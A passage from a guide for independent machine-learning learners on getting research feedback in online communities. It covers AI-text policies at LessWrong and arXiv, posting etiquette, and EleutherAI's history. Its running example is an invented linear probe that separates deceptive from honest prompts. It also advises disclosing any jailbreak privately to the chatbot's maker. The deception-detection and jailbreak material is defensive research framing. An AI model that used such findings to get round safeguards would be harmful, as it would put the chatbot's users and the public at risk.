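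In 2026 another commenter said they had recognised their own project in the list of warning signs. They felt crushed and humiliated, but half convinced themselves that the warning didn't apply and kept working. They wrote to experts and never heard back, and they didn't want to post their ideas publicly in case the ideas were good. They decided to prepare a paper for peer review, because reviewers would be obliged to honestly try to evaluate it. It isn't clear from the comment whether the ideas were any good.

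eggsyntax's list says that people in this situation may be puzzled that nobody answers them. The commenter's experience shows why silence is hard to interpret, since experts who receive dozens of AI-assisted theories will ignore the sound ones along with the rest. A small, specific question in a public channel is easier to answer than a theory sent by email, and it doesn't require giving away the whole idea.

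### LessWrong's rules on AI text

In 2025, LessWrong's moderators asked people who used AI for writing assistance to spend at least one minute per 50 words on the text. Authors had to verify and understand everything in it, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* also allowed AI text of any quality in a labelled, collapsible section, provided the post made sense without it.

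The moderators later called this a de facto ban because of the style rule. They also admitted enforcing it mostly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones.

LessWrong's *Moderation Log* publishes the reasons for rejecting posts. In one list of ten, at least some of them from mid-2025, seven carry the label "No LLM generated, heavily assisted/co-written, or otherwise reliant work". Of the other three, moderators found two difficult to evaluate, with possible warning signs, and one "not obviously not" the work of a language model. One of the seven was rejected even though its author had written that ChatGPT only helped with editing and summarising, and that all the core arguments were their own. In *a letter to the editor*, a new member who had gone through the rejected posts to learn what the site allows was surprised by how many the moderators had rejected as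 AI-written.

The site replaced this policy in early 2026. According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, AI output now belongs in a marked block that names the model. The rule covers text an LLM wrote, even if a person then revised it, and text a person wrote that an LLM substantially rewrote. It doesn't cover light AI editing, code, or facts and arguments that a person found with an LLM's help and put into their own words. An automated detector rejects posts that score above a threshold, and the moderators said they would lower that threshold. They also warned that a new user's post is unlikely to be approved if it is mostly AI blocks.

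Moderators have rules against AI-written posts because readers treat a post as the author's testimony. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a claim, "I didn't write that sentence" doesn't answer the question. AI editing can cause the same problem if it adds a qualifier or swaps a word and the author doesn't notice that the sentence no longer says what they believe.

Neel Nanda objected. He dictates rough drafts, has Gemini turn the recording into text in his own style, and edits the result. On his reading, he would have had to label several widely read posts as AI output, including his guide to becoming a mechanistic interpretability researcher. The moderators replied that the detector gave all four posts he listed a score of zero, and that dictation with light editing was fine. But they refused to let authors decide whether they stood behind a text, saying that new users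 often got this wrong and experienced members did too.

An independent learner has no reputation to offset an AI detector's score and may not get the allowances Nanda got. It is safer for them to write the text themselves and ask an AI system to point out unclear sentences without rewriting them.

### arXiv's penalties

arXiv is the website where most machine learning researchers post their papers before peer review. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. By September 2026 the figure was 40,363, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's own announcement of stricter limits. Those submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or about one for every four or five papers. Since 1 October 2026, an author may submit two new papers a month and have three active at a time. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv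 improves its moderation and works out what to expect from authors who use AI.

arXiv allows authors to use AI tools, but they must report significant use and take full responsibility for the result. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the penalty for failing to check AI output. As Research Information reports, the author receives a one-year ban, and afterwards arXiv will accept their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has done so. The evidence must be "incontrovertible", such as references to papers that don't exist. 404 Media quotes another of his examples, a chatbot's note left in a table telling the author to fill in the real numbers.

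arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a slightly milder procedure two months later. He told CERN Courier (2026) that authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and that arXiv requires peer-reviewed papers "in a number of cases", depending on the offence. Typically, three such papers are enough to lift the restriction. That is still a heavy penalty for an independent learner, who may take years to publish three papers.

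Research integrity experts welcomed the ban, but some doubted that arXiv could enforce it on so many papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Sigurðsson himself says detection tools go out of date quickly as AI systems change and authors adapt. A careless paper may well get through, and its invented references will stay on the public record under the author's name.

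Since 21 January 2026, first-time arXiv posters have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Jones, 2026). Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones that the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish. arXiv's moderators don't give feedback, and they may decline course projects or papers that need a lot of revision. An independent learner therefore needs a knowledgeable human reader before submitting to arXiv.

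### What counts as evidence of effort now

LessWrong's and arXiv's rules don't apply on Discord or Slack, where each community sets its own. A learner should check a server's rules for one on AI text, but a community without a written rule may still have an unwritten one. Until August 2026, the Rust programming language's moderators had no published rules on AI-written contributions and enforced their private ones inconsistently, according to Rust Blog's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026). If a server's rules don't mention AI text, a learner can ask a moderator or avoid posting any.

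Before chatbots, a long, well-organised message suggested that somebody had spent time on it. One LessWrong commenter called writing a text yourself a "proof-of-work" that LLMs have greatly weakened. An honest beginner who writes fluently may now look like someone who pasted in a chatbot's answer.

Some moderators have resorted to requiring a track record. In October 2026 a moderator of r/opensource, a Reddit forum for open-source software, announced a ban on projects that use AI or that AI helped to make. According to Help Net Security's *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (2026), projects must also be at least a year old with about three contributors, and the person posting needs a year-old account with a substantial history on Reddit. These rules excluded a developer who had maintained a package alone for nine years, without AI. Because the moderators couldn't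 tell AI-written text from AI-translated text, they also told people who don't speak English to go elsewhere. Another moderator publicly disagreed with that rule.

If research channels went the same way, they would shut out most independent learners, who work alone and have new accounts. Learners can make this less likely by posting things that a reader can check. Code that reproduces the 94% is useful even if an AI system wrote part of it, because a reader can run it. A plot of the probe's accuracy at every layer, with the word-counting baseline on the same axes, is harder to produce without doing the experiment. The same is true of a list of ten statements the probe got wrong, particularly with a comment on what they have in common.

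Follow-up questions are the most revealing check on whether someone did the work they posted. If asked "Why layer 14?", the person who ran the experiment can answer "I tried all 32 layers on a validation set and 14 was best, but 12 to 17 were within a point of each other." A chatbot could write that too, but the next question will be about the code or the plot, and an invented answer won't match them. Learners who don't know the answer can say so and run the test.

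People who write in a second language have a harder time because translation tools can make their text look AI-written. They can write short sentences in their own English, mistakes included, or post the original beneath a translation and say which tool they used. If an AI system wrote the plotting code or suggested the baseline, saying so also shows a reviewer where to look first for mistakes.

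## Writing a request for review

Once a result has survived an AI system's objections, the learner can show it to people. The etiquette for this is older than Discord and Slack. Most of it comes from volunteers who answered technical questions on mailing lists and in chat rooms, and wrote down what would make the questions easier to answer. Hambridge (1995), in *Netiquette Guidelines*, collected advice for people new to the internet and its customs. Raymond and Moen, in *How To Ask Questions The Smart Way*, cover technical questions in much more detail and usually give the reason for a rule. Many software projects link to this guide from their help pages.

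That guide grew out of a problem Raymond had in August 2001, when his computer kept freezing. He wrote to the Linux kernel developers' mailing list, described the tests he had already run, and asked which others might narrow down the cause. The members gave him the information he needed. One of them told him afterwards that this had worked because of how he asked, not because people on the list knew his name. Raymond was certain this was right, but they did know his name, so his own case can't settle whether it mattered.

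Nobody seems to have tested this advice on requests for research feedback, though the people who wrote it know what made them answer or ignore a question. Someone with a programming question can usually run the answer to see whether it works, but "does this result mean anything?" may have no answer that anyone can check. A request for review has to replace that question with one a reader can answer and check.

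### Before writing anything

EleutherAI asks newcomers to read the rules, explore the server to see who is working on what, and then introduce themselves. Hambridge advised reading a mailing list for one to two months before posting. On a server with a searchable history, a newcomer can read two months of a quiet channel in an evening, so the week already spent choosing a community is probably enough. It helps to notice how members present their own results, including how long their messages are, whether they attach plots, and whether they put the details in a thread.

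The next step is to choose the channel. DataTalks.Club's *Community guidelines*, for a Slack workspace about data and machine learning, tell members to post machine learning questions in the data science channel, where the people interested in the subject are, rather than in the general one. Raymond and Moen add that a forum's name can mislead, so newcomers should look for a description of what belongs there. A channel called "interpretability" may be only for links to papers. A project channel is for questions about that project, even if its members would be good judges of other work.

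Before posting, Raymond and Moen recommend a keyword search of the archive for earlier answers. Even a search that finds nothing helps people ask a better question. They also recommend mentioning the search in the post, so that nobody suggests it and the next person who searches for the same words finds the new thread.

*How To Ask Questions The Smart Way* lists seven things to try before asking: the archive, the web, the manual, the list of frequent questions, an experiment, a skilled friend and the source code. Evans, in *How to ask good questions*, finds that guide hostile and thinks it puts an unreasonable burden on the person asking. She sometimes asks things she could have looked up and doesn't think that's a serious problem, but she usually does a little research first because it makes her questions more specific. Independent learners have a particular reason to agree with her, since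 many of them post because they have no skilled friend to ask. An hour of searching is a reasonable limit for most questions.

### What to keep out of a public channel

A learner should decide what to withhold before writing the post, because a post is hard to take back. Most newcomers worry about being scooped. Phang and colleagues take this risk seriously too, since industry labs and well-funded academic groups can carry out some ideas faster than volunteers can. EleutherAI has tried to protect its members' credit by citing their old tweets and blogging about findings that don't become papers. Phang and colleagues admit that this doesn't always work, but call scooping "an acceptable sacrifice" for the good that openness has done. Openness lets researchers with similar problems join the discussion and offer suggestions, and lets volunteers pick up a project without waiting for permission.

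Phang and colleagues don't say how often anyone scooped them, so a reader can't tell how much harm the policy has done. EleutherAI also had several well-known projects, so it could lose one idea and still have the others. An independent learner may have only one result and hope to use it in job applications. But few people want to steal a beginner's probe, and anyone with the resources to finish it faster probably has ideas of their own.

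Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a result took a learner 100 hours and there is a 1% chance that somebody copies it from a chat channel. The expected loss from posting is one hour. If there is a 30% chance that a reply saves the learner ten hours of pointless work, the expected gain is three hours, so posting is worth it. But if the learner has found a clever method that anyone could reproduce in an afternoon, the chance of copying might be 10% and the loss 200 hours. The expected loss is then 20 hours, which is more than a quick reply is likely to save.

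Other open groups have kept their early work private. LAION had a private server, and BigScience, a large collaboration on language models, ran on an invitation-only Slack, according to Phang and colleagues. An independent learner can also show the idea to one trusted person, or publish a dated write-up before posting in a channel. A chat message is poor proof of who had an idea first, particularly on a free Slack workspace, where messages are hidden after 90 days. It's often enough to post the result without describing the next experiment. Work with co-authors should stay private until they have all agreed to share it.

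Some information could also help people do harm. Phang and colleagues write that EleutherAI considers this risk carefully before releasing a major model or dataset, but can't scrutinize everything people say in its channels as closely. It relies on members to share information responsibly, so the person posting may be the only one who checks a post for this risk.

A learner can ask whether the post would help someone do something dangerous that they couldn't learn to do from a search. A linear probe is a standard published method, so a post about one is normally fine. But if the learner, while writing deceptive prompts, finds one that reliably makes a public chatbot explain how to make a weapon, they should send it to the company that runs the chatbot instead of posting it. Datasets full of dangerous instructions should also stay out of the channel. A description and a few harmless examples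 are usually enough for a first request.

Deciding what to share is hardest when the learner can't tell whether the information is dangerous without showing it to someone. They can write publicly, "I have a result about jailbreaks that I'd rather not post. Who could I ask about it privately?" This is one of the few situations where it makes sense to ask for a person before asking the question. They should pick someone with a record of work on the subject and share only the detail that person needs to judge the danger.

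The last risk is that people may be able to read a post long after the conversation ends. Hambridge reminded people in 1995 that their "present or next boss" might read what they wrote on a mailing list, and that archives might keep it for a very long time. The community around Ubuntu, a version of Linux, has used a bot to log its chat channels and put the logs online, and it warns on its help pages that other people may be logging the channels without permission. On Discord and Slack, any member can take a screenshot, and deleting the message won't delete the screenshot.

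Being wrong in public is usually harmless, and the learner can post a correction in the same thread. Sharing a notebook can do more harm, because it may contain a password or an API key, the code that lets a program use a paid account. The learner should also check the data for personal information and anything that belongs to an employer. Hambridge asks people to get permission before passing on a private message, which covers feedback given in confidence. A nickname offers some protection, but learners who want credit later should use the same one everywhere.

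### A vague post and a better one

The following example is invented. A learner has written 900 prompts, half telling a language model to answer honestly and half telling it to deceive the user. The learner records the model's activations on each prompt, trains a linear probe on 500 of them, uses another 100 to choose the layer, and tests the probe on the remaining 300. It sorts 94% of those correctly. A baseline that sees only how often each word occurs in a prompt gets 90%. The learner goes to an interpretability channel and posts:

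> thoughts on my deception detector?

Anyone who wants to help must first ask what it detects, in which model, how well, and compared with what. Most people will scroll past. This version gives them something to answer:

> **My linear probe distinguishes deceptive prompts from honest ones slightly better than word counts do.** On 300 held-out prompts (from a set of 900), the probe gets 94% and a classifier that sees only word counts gets 90%. They disagree on 28 prompts, and the probe is right on 20 of those. The activations come from layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, and the plot shows the probe's accuracy at all 32 layers, with the word-count score as a dashed line. I've checked that no prompt is in both the training and test sets, I chose the layer on 100 separate prompts, and the probe drops to 51% with shuffled labels. I searched this server for "deception probe" and found two threads, but neither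 used a word-count baseline. The code and data are here (link), with the saved activations included, so it runs on a laptop in about a minute. **Which one control would best show whether the probe uses anything besides vocabulary?** The message and plot should take about three minutes, and you don't need to open the code. Thanks for reading.

The rewritten claim drops the phrase "deception detector", which suggests a tool that catches a model lying, because the learner has only shown that the activations differ between two kinds of prompt. Raymond and Moen tell people to describe a problem's symptoms and leave the diagnosis to others, and a research claim benefits from the same restraint. Readers who think "detector" is an exaggeration will argue about the word instead of helping with the experiment.

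The first sentence also has to work for people who are skimming. For email subject lines, Raymond and Moen recommend naming the thing and then describing how it differs from what one would expect. In a chat message, "linear probe" can name the thing and "slightly better than word counts" can describe the difference.

**The main number and its baseline.** The probe gets 282 of the 300 prompts right and the baseline gets 270, so the result depends on a lead of only 12 prompts.

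The post gives the number of disagreements, which takes one line of code to count, because the percentages don't show how easily chance could produce the 12-prompt difference. If the two classifiers were equally good, each would be equally likely to be right when they disagreed, and 28 disagreements would split 20 to 8 or more unevenly about 4% of the time. But the same two scores could also come from 48 disagreements split 30 to 18. Equally good classifiers would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, so the learner would have much less reason to think one was better.

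A request for review should include one plot. If the result is about layer 14 of a 32-layer model, for example, a plot of all 32 layers shows why that layer was chosen. The plot should be an ordinary image that opens in the chat, with both axes labelled. Raymond and Moen warn that people will skip a question that is hard to read, and their complaint about Word attachments applies equally to a plot that readers have to open a notebook to see.

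The list of what the learner has checked answers the questions an experienced reader would ask first, and it keeps people from suggesting things the learner has already tried. The shuffled labels test for mistakes in the code. Random labels leave the probe nothing to learn, so it should score about 50%, and a score of 70% would mean that information about the test set was leaking into training. The list can only cover problems the learner has thought of, however, and this dataset has a flaw that nobody could find from the message alone.

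**Code that runs.** Raymond and Moen ask people to cut a failing program down to the smallest version that still fails. Doing this shows readers that the person is serious, gets more useful answers, and often reveals the mistake. For the probe, this means removing the abandoned experiments from the notebook and saving the activations, so that nobody needs to download the model. Phang and colleagues report that many people made their own variants of a text-to-image notebook that EleutherAI shared publicly. Few learners' notebooks will be that popular, but a notebook has to run before others can build on it.

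**One answerable question.** "Thoughts?" could be a request for anything from a spelling correction to a week's work. Raymond and Moen explain that the people best able to answer are also the busiest, and that they see open-ended questions as open-ended demands on their time. Evans prefers questions whose answer is a fact. Instead of "How do SQL joins work?", she would ask whether a particular database always sorts the columns before joining tables. The learner is asking for an opinion, but a small one, and can test the answer the same day.

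For questions about concepts, Evans also suggests stating what you understand so far and asking, "Is that right?" Someone once told her they thought the internet's address system used a chain of recursive servers. There is only one such server, and because they had said what they thought, the mistake was easy to correct. A learner might write, "I think shuffling the labels rules out leakage between the training and test sets. Is that right?" A knowledgeable reader could point out that shuffling catches some kinds of leakage and misses others. Raymond and Moen advise against yes-or-no questions, but this one includes enough detail that a bare "yes" is unlikely.

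Before interrupting a colleague, Evans considers whether the question will save her as much time as it takes them. If five minutes of their time saves two hours of hers, asking is well worth it. Strangers can't make this calculation unless the post says how long the review will take. The estimate has to be honest, because a reader who spends thirty minutes on a review that was supposed to take three won't open the next request.

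A request for code review is different and deserves its own message and time estimate. Raymond and Moen suggest saying at the start that you want a review, and which parts need it most and why. A request might read, "I'd like someone to check the 40 lines that pick which token's activations I save. It should take about 20 minutes. I'm not sure they handle padding correctly."

"Can anyone help?" is unnecessary in a message that already contains a question. Calling the request urgent makes people less likely to answer, and so does a paragraph apologising for being a beginner, which Raymond and Moen describe as grovelling. Learners should write the post themselves, since many readers distrust AI-written text.

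### Posting it

The rewritten post may still be too long for some channels. Libera.Chat is a network of chat rooms used mainly by open-source projects, and its *Guidelines, recommendations and best practices* suggest pasting no more than about three lines. Raymond and Moen likewise recommend opening with one line in a chat room. On Discord or Slack, the first message has to include the question. The learner can put the claim, the two scores and the plot there too, and the rest in a thread underneath.

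Many newcomers begin with a question that seems polite, such as "Does anyone here know about probes?" *Don't ask to ask, just ask*, a short web page that people post in reply, argues against this. Anyone who says yes is agreeing to look into a problem without knowing what it is. People who know the subject may also hesitate to call themselves experts, and someone who isn't an expert may know the answer.

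It also wastes time, as a moderator of a programming server on Discord with almost 20,000 members explains in *The dos and don'ts of large, online communities*. Suppose a learner in Manila asks at 10 pm whether anyone knows about probes. Somebody in Boston says yes at 3 am Manila time. The learner sees this at 8 am and posts the real question. By then it's evening in Boston, so the answer arrives the next morning there, 23 hours after the first message. If the learner had posted the whole question at the start, the answer could have been there by 8 am.

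The learner should then post the request in one place only. The Odin Project's *Community Rules*, for people learning web development, tell members to ask a question in only one channel. Libera.Chat explains that copies lead to duplicate work. If the learner posts the probe in three communities and a member of each spends 20 minutes working out the same missing control, two of them have wasted their time. They may also notice the duplication, since people who answer interpretability questions tend to belong to several of these servers.

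Hambridge's older advice was less strict, and allowed people to send a message to several related groups if they apologised for it. On Usenet, the discussion system of the time, she recommended cross-posting an article of interest to several groups instead of posting separate copies. Posts on two Discord servers are always separate copies, and people on one can't see the answers on the other. If the first community doesn't answer, the learner can try a second, link to the first post and mention any replies it has since received.

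The guides disagree about posting the same request again in the same channel. Raymond and Moen call it a bad idea, because the person with the answer may be asleep. The Discord moderator thinks it's fine after a few hours if the question has scrolled off the screen. A research request takes longer to answer than a programming question, so waiting a day or two is better. The second message should link to the first and add something new, such as a control the learner has run since.

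The learner should also not try to attract attention with mentions, which notify the people they name. TWIML's *Community Code of Conduct*, for a machine learning community on Slack, points out that the person may be offline or unable to help, and that nobody likes a notification from an impatient stranger at 3 am.

### Why not send a private message

Most of the guides advise posting the probe in a channel rather than sending it straight to an expert. Raymond and Moen's main reason is that other members can correct a public answer. If someone recommends the wrong control in a private message, the learner has no way of knowing. They add that people who answer questions like others to see that they know the subject, and that a public answer can help many people. TWIML and the Discord moderator also say that public answers can help people who search the archive later.

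Private messages also put all the work on a few people. According to Raymond and Moen, contributors to popular projects have stopped supporting them because the email from strangers became unbearable. The Discord moderator adds that members have more than once reported abuse or illegal activity in private messages, and that moderators can do little about conversations they can't see. Newcomers should be careful with strangers who offer private help, especially those who ask for money, passwords or unpublished data.

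There are exceptions. EleutherAI invites newcomers to message the leaders of projects that interest them, and project leaders who are recruiting volunteers presumably expect such messages. Nanda suggests messaging people who have already replied to a post. In other cases the learner can ask in the channel, "Would it be all right if I sent you the dataset privately?" If the person is busy, someone else in the channel may offer to help. Hambridge advises anyone who writes to a stranger to accept gracefully if the stranger doesn't want to talk.

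### Staying to answer, and reporting back

The learner should post when they have an hour or two free to answer questions. A reader who asks "Which token did you use?" is looking at the result right then, and may have moved on by the evening. Keeping the notebook open lets the learner reply with a number or a plot. Cohere Labs tells its Discord members to right-click a thread and choose "join" to get notifications of new replies, and to set the channel to notify them of all messages.

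Raymond and Moen expect people to look up an unfamiliar term before asking what it means, and to show what they found. Evans, who is mostly writing about colleagues, thinks that stopping someone to ask is a sign of confidence. In a chat, the learner has time to do both. Suppose someone recommends a "difference-in-means" probe. The learner can search for the term and find that the probe averages the activations for each class and uses the direction from one average to the other. They can then write, "So I'd subtract the average for honest prompts from the average for deceptive ones. Should I do that at layer 14, or pick the layer again?" The learner has shown that they understood the suggestion, and has asked only what the search couldn't settle.

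After trying the advice, the learner should say what happened. Hambridge asked people who posted a question to follow it with a summary of the answers, not copies of the messages. Raymond and Moen consider the follow-up more important than conventional politeness, because people who helped want to know how the problem ended. They suggest posting it in the original thread, describing what worked before any dead ends, and naming the people who helped.

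For the invented probe, an update might read: "Thanks, both. The difference-in-means probe gets 93% on the same 300 prompts, so the result doesn't depend much on how I trained the probe. I still haven't tried prompts written by somebody else, but I'll do that this week and post the result here." The two people who answered learn that their time was useful, and anyone who opens the thread later can see what the learner has and hasn't tested. If the advice didn't help, the learner should say so and give the number.

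Learners can also give back to the community by answering questions. Evans recommends this to people who are new to a project, since explaining something they have just learned helps them understand it. Someone who spent last week learning how to shuffle labels properly can help the next person who asks.

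## What happens to a question or result after it is posted

The learner has now posted the claim about deceptive and honest prompts, with the two scores, a plot and a question about controls. At first, anyone who opens the channel will see the message at the bottom, but each new message pushes it up. Chatterjee, Damevski and colleagues published a dataset in 2020 of 437,893 messages that members of three Slack communities for programmers wrote over two years, or about 200 a day in each community. If each community had used a single channel, a message would have scrolled off a fifteen-message screen in under two hours, and sooner at busy times. Once a message is off the screen, only people who scroll back or search will find it.

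Most of the attention therefore has to come from people who are online soon after the message appears. The best figures on when people are active come from Gitter, a chat service for software developers. *A First Look at Developers' Live Chat on Gitter* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) analysed data covering 95,416 people and 1.4 million messages from the main rooms of eight large communities, each devoted to a piece of software such as Docker or Angular. The rooms were busiest at 9–10, 13–14 and 18–21 UTC and quietest from 1 to 6 UTC, which is night in Europe and evening in California. Weekdays were busier than weekends, especially Wednesdays and Thursdays.

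In Manila, the three busy periods fall at 5–6 pm, 9–10 pm and 2–5 am. A learner there who posts at 5 pm can reply to the first group that evening and read the replies from the Americas the next morning.

Research servers may be active at different hours, because many members do research in their spare time. Connor Leahy once explained a delay at EleutherAI by saying that everyone involved had a day job. The timestamps on a channel's most detailed replies are a better guide to those hours than the Gitter averages, and a learner who has counted two weeks of answered questions will already have seen them.

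### What studies of developer chats measured

Replies on Gitter usually came quickly, but some conversations got none. Shi and colleagues used software to separate the interleaved messages into 173,278 conversations. The first reply took 220 seconds on average, and 80% of conversations had one within 343 seconds. They also read 749 conversations by hand. Nobody replied in 24% of these, and in another 1% the person who had asked found the answer alone.

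Both results need some correction before a learner relies on them. The longest wait in the dataset was 1,264 seconds, or about 21 minutes, but in rooms with thousands of members around the world, some people must have replied the next morning. The software probably counted late replies as new conversations, so the 220 seconds describes only fast replies. It also sorted messages imperfectly, scoring only 0.47 out of 1 on one of four accuracy measures when the researchers compared its sorting with their own.

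The 24% is probably too low. Shi and colleagues found conversations by picking messages at random and tracing the conversation around each one, so a ten-message conversation was ten times as likely to be picked as a single unanswered question. They also left out conversations with a lot of code or many typing errors, which may have gone unanswered more often than the rest.

Answers on Slack often took several messages to work out. In *Exploratory Study of Slack Q&A Chats as a Mining Source*, Chatterjee and colleagues (2019) downloaded the discussions of four programming-language communities daily for 489 days and extracted 23,893 conversations. They read 400 of these by hand and found that 91.5% were questions and answers about software. The 400 conversations contained 393 questions, 447 answers and 1,947 comments clarifying a question or answer, about five per question. Some questions will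 have had several answers, so others may have had none.

These studies are about help with software, which is easier to give than a review of research. In the conversations that Shi and colleagues read, the most common topic was how to use a programming interface (29%), followed by errors (12%). Someone who knows the library can often answer such a question from memory, and the person asking can test the answer immediately. Only 6% of the conversations were labelled "review", which is probably the closest category to what the learner wants. There seems to be no comparable study of research channels. A reasonable guess is that quick replies to a research post also arrive within minutes or hours, but that a larger share of posts get no reply.

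At PLDI 2020, a programming-languages conference held online, attendees asked questions about papers on Slack and the authors replied live. In comments collected for *A report on the first virtual PLDI conference* (2020), one person liked that authors could answer more questions than the session had time for, and another liked that the discussion could continue afterwards. Others complained about Slack's threads and about time differences. But the authors were answering questions about their own papers at an agreed time, and nobody in a chat community has agreed to be there when a learner posts.

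### Four common outcomes

**Nobody answers.** The channel may have few people who can. Of the eight Gitter communities, the closest to a machine learning community was the room for DL4J, a deep learning library. About 51% of the people there only started conversations, 11% only replied to other people's, and 37% did both. In the Ethereum room, 82% only started them. Three of the eight communities were organised around a single central member, and Shi and colleagues point out that such a community is in trouble when that person is away. A good post may go unanswered because the two people who know about probes didn't open Discord that day, so a lack of replies is very weak evidence about the result.

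A post is more likely to get no reply when it asks an open question, appears at a quiet hour, or concerns something none of the regulars work on. A learner can fix the first two problems, but the third is a reason to try another community.

**The post may get only a reaction or a word of praise.** An emoji or a "nice plot!" takes little effort, so this is likely when the result looks attractive but the question would take work to answer. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, readers vote on answers and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. Most chat platforms have no such marks, as Chatterjee, Damevski and colleagues point out in *Automatically Identifying the Quality of Developer Chats for Post Hoc Use*. A thumbs-up may mean that someone checked the numbers, or only that they saw the message and wanted to be encouraging. The learner can reply, "Thanks!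 Was there anything about the baseline you weren't sure of?", since the person has at least read the first line and is probably still online.

**A post may get a short objection or a link.** For the deception probe, someone might write, "Your training and test prompts cover the same topics. Try holding out a whole topic." They can type that in twenty seconds, but only because the post said how the learner split the data. In a conversation that Shi and colleagues reproduce, an Angular user wrote that unwanted quotation marks were appearing on the screen and that they didn't know what else to try. The reply was "I'm having trouble understanding what's going on", with a request for an example that others could run. The user could have included one in the original message, so Shi and colleagues recommend posting example code or data from the start.

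Links to papers come from people who have recently read them. A message is more likely to get a link if it uses the standard name for a method, because a regular who is skimming will recognise "linear probe" but may not recognise "truth direction classifier".

**A thread that leads to an experiment** is the rarest outcome, and it usually needs a regular whose own work overlaps with the post. For example, someone who spent the previous month writing deceptive prompts may have 200 of them and be curious how the poster's probe does on them. The poster's history matters too. If a regular has seen the poster run a suggested control and report the number the next day, they know another suggestion won't be wasted. Newcomers can start building this history by acting on the first reply they get.

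On Gitter, conversations in which people tried several solutions before one worked lasted an hour on average, longer than any other type Shi and colleagues describe. People in a research thread may have to wait overnight for a training run, so the learner should say when the result will be ready, for example, "Running it now, should have numbers by tomorrow evening."

### How a discussion becomes a project

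At EleutherAI, some threads have grown into research projects with several authors. Phang and colleagues described the usual path in 2022. A new paper or finding, or a question left over from another project, starts a discussion. One member runs the initial experiments alone. If the results interest other people, the member recruits volunteers, and once the plan is clear enough they can ask for time on the group's shared computers. The project may then get its own channel, where other members can read updates, help with a bug or suggest an experiment. The group announces the finished work to the whole server.

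An independent learner without any of the resources can copy the order of these steps, running an experiment alone before asking for volunteers. People who join can then see that the idea has produced something, and they don't have to do the first and most uncertain part of the work.

Phang and colleagues also report that EleutherAI had few discussion channels, so several conversations ran through the same one at once. They accept this because it let people see what others were doing and join in. They attribute members' readiness to share negative results partly to Discord's association with gaming, which made the tone lighter. A learner who posts a failed probe can expect some interest, particularly from anyone about to try the same thing.

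Their account is enthusiastic, and they had an interest in the group's success. EleutherAI's later posts allow a partial check. In March 2023, EleutherAI wrote that it had gone through a "prolonged lull" between April and July 2022, when members sometimes wondered whether the group was over. Former leaders had taken jobs elsewhere, and the remaining active members were mostly working on other groups' projects. Others then left for more active places, and the server became quieter still.

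Phang and colleagues, writing later the same year, mention volunteers who drift away or deliver late, but not the lull. They call the way projects start "entirely grassroots", but the recovery took deliberate effort by Stella Biderman, who now helps to run the institute. She opened a channel for her own interpretability project, persuaded two other researchers to run theirs on the server, and helped contributors find funding for part-time work. In another post that month, EleutherAI said that doing cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour job was "unsustainable for most contributors", and gave this as the reason for becoming an institute. A project channel full of volunteers can go quiet in a few weeks, so it may help a learner who joins one to ask who is being paid to keep it going.

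Phang and colleagues wrote that new members could quickly be absorbed into existing projects. But in May 2026, EleutherAI wrote that it had noticed an influx of people with no research experience who wanted to help, and that it had no good way of bringing them in. Its summer programme grew out of a conversation about this in the off-topic channel. More than 500 people applied for the first edition in August 2025, and 142 got places on 12 projects. Two projects stopped after the first week, and 99 of the participants (70%) were still active at the end. The programme led to at least four papers, all accepted at workshops or similar sessions, and most of the participants who worked on them had never published before.

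These are good numbers for unpaid research, but they come from a programme with mentors, a fixed end date and an application form. Its organisers expect to keep a smaller share of participants next time. Ordinary channels have none of that structure, so people who join one are probably much less likely to finish something.

Early in 2022, Biderman and two others developed the "tuned lens", a method for reading a language model's intermediate layers as guesses about the next word. The project stalled because one of them started a company and the others were busy. Nora Belrose later picked it up after a friend told her about the research in one of EleutherAI's channels. She went on to use the group's computers and volunteers for several projects, including one on detecting "deceptive-like" behaviour. By March 2023 nearly a dozen people were writing papers in this area, and the original channel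 had become so crowded that the group set up a new section of the server.

The same thing happened in other subjects. *Alignment Research @ EleutherAI* describes how one alignment channel became many. A channel about reproducing AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, attracted so many biologists and chemists that EleutherAI moved the group to its own server within a year. A recent split is a good sign for a learner, though the right place to post may have moved.

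### How many eyes it takes to find a bug

Phang and colleagues expect an open project's audience to find its bugs. Whether it does depends on how many people run the code or read it closely, usually far fewer than are on the server.

Suppose that 200 people are active on a server, 40 of them see the learner's message, ten enlarge the plot and two run the code. If each person who runs it has a 20% chance of noticing a particular bug, the chance that at least one of the two notices it is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. With ten people running the code, it would be 89%, and with all 200, someone would almost certainly notice the bug. These numbers are made up, but having ten people run the code instead of two would help far more than adding 1,800 members who only read the message.

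The calculation also assumes that each person has a separate chance of noticing the mistake, which is often untrue because everyone who runs the same notebook gets the same 94%. EleutherAI found an example when testing language models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. A model can be scored on which letter, from A to D, it gives the highest probability, or on which full answer it does. In EleutherAI's tests, the second method raised scores about as much as going from a model with 6.7 billion parameters to one with 175 billion. Ten people could use the same method, get the same score, and still draw the wrong conclusion by comparing it with a score from the other method.

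In late 2021, EleutherAI was training GPT-NeoX-20B, which became the largest publicly available English language model when it was released. The charts of the training run were public, but the group didn't announce them because members were curious to see who would notice. As far as they could tell, the first person to notice was an anonymous user of the forum 4chan, whom everyone ignored. Other 4chan users found the run again more than a week later. An announced result should get more attention, but this suggests that a public link on its own brings in very few reviewers.

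The group also promised to share partly trained versions of the model with anyone who asked. About a year after the release, it had received "zero serious requests". EleutherAI released its next set of models, Pythia, to everyone in December 2022. Within a week two papers had cited it and a dozen people had written to say they were excited. Pythia suited researchers better because it was designed for studying how models change during training, so the difference isn't all due to access. But having to ask will have put some people off, and a learner who writes "code available on request" should expect few requests.

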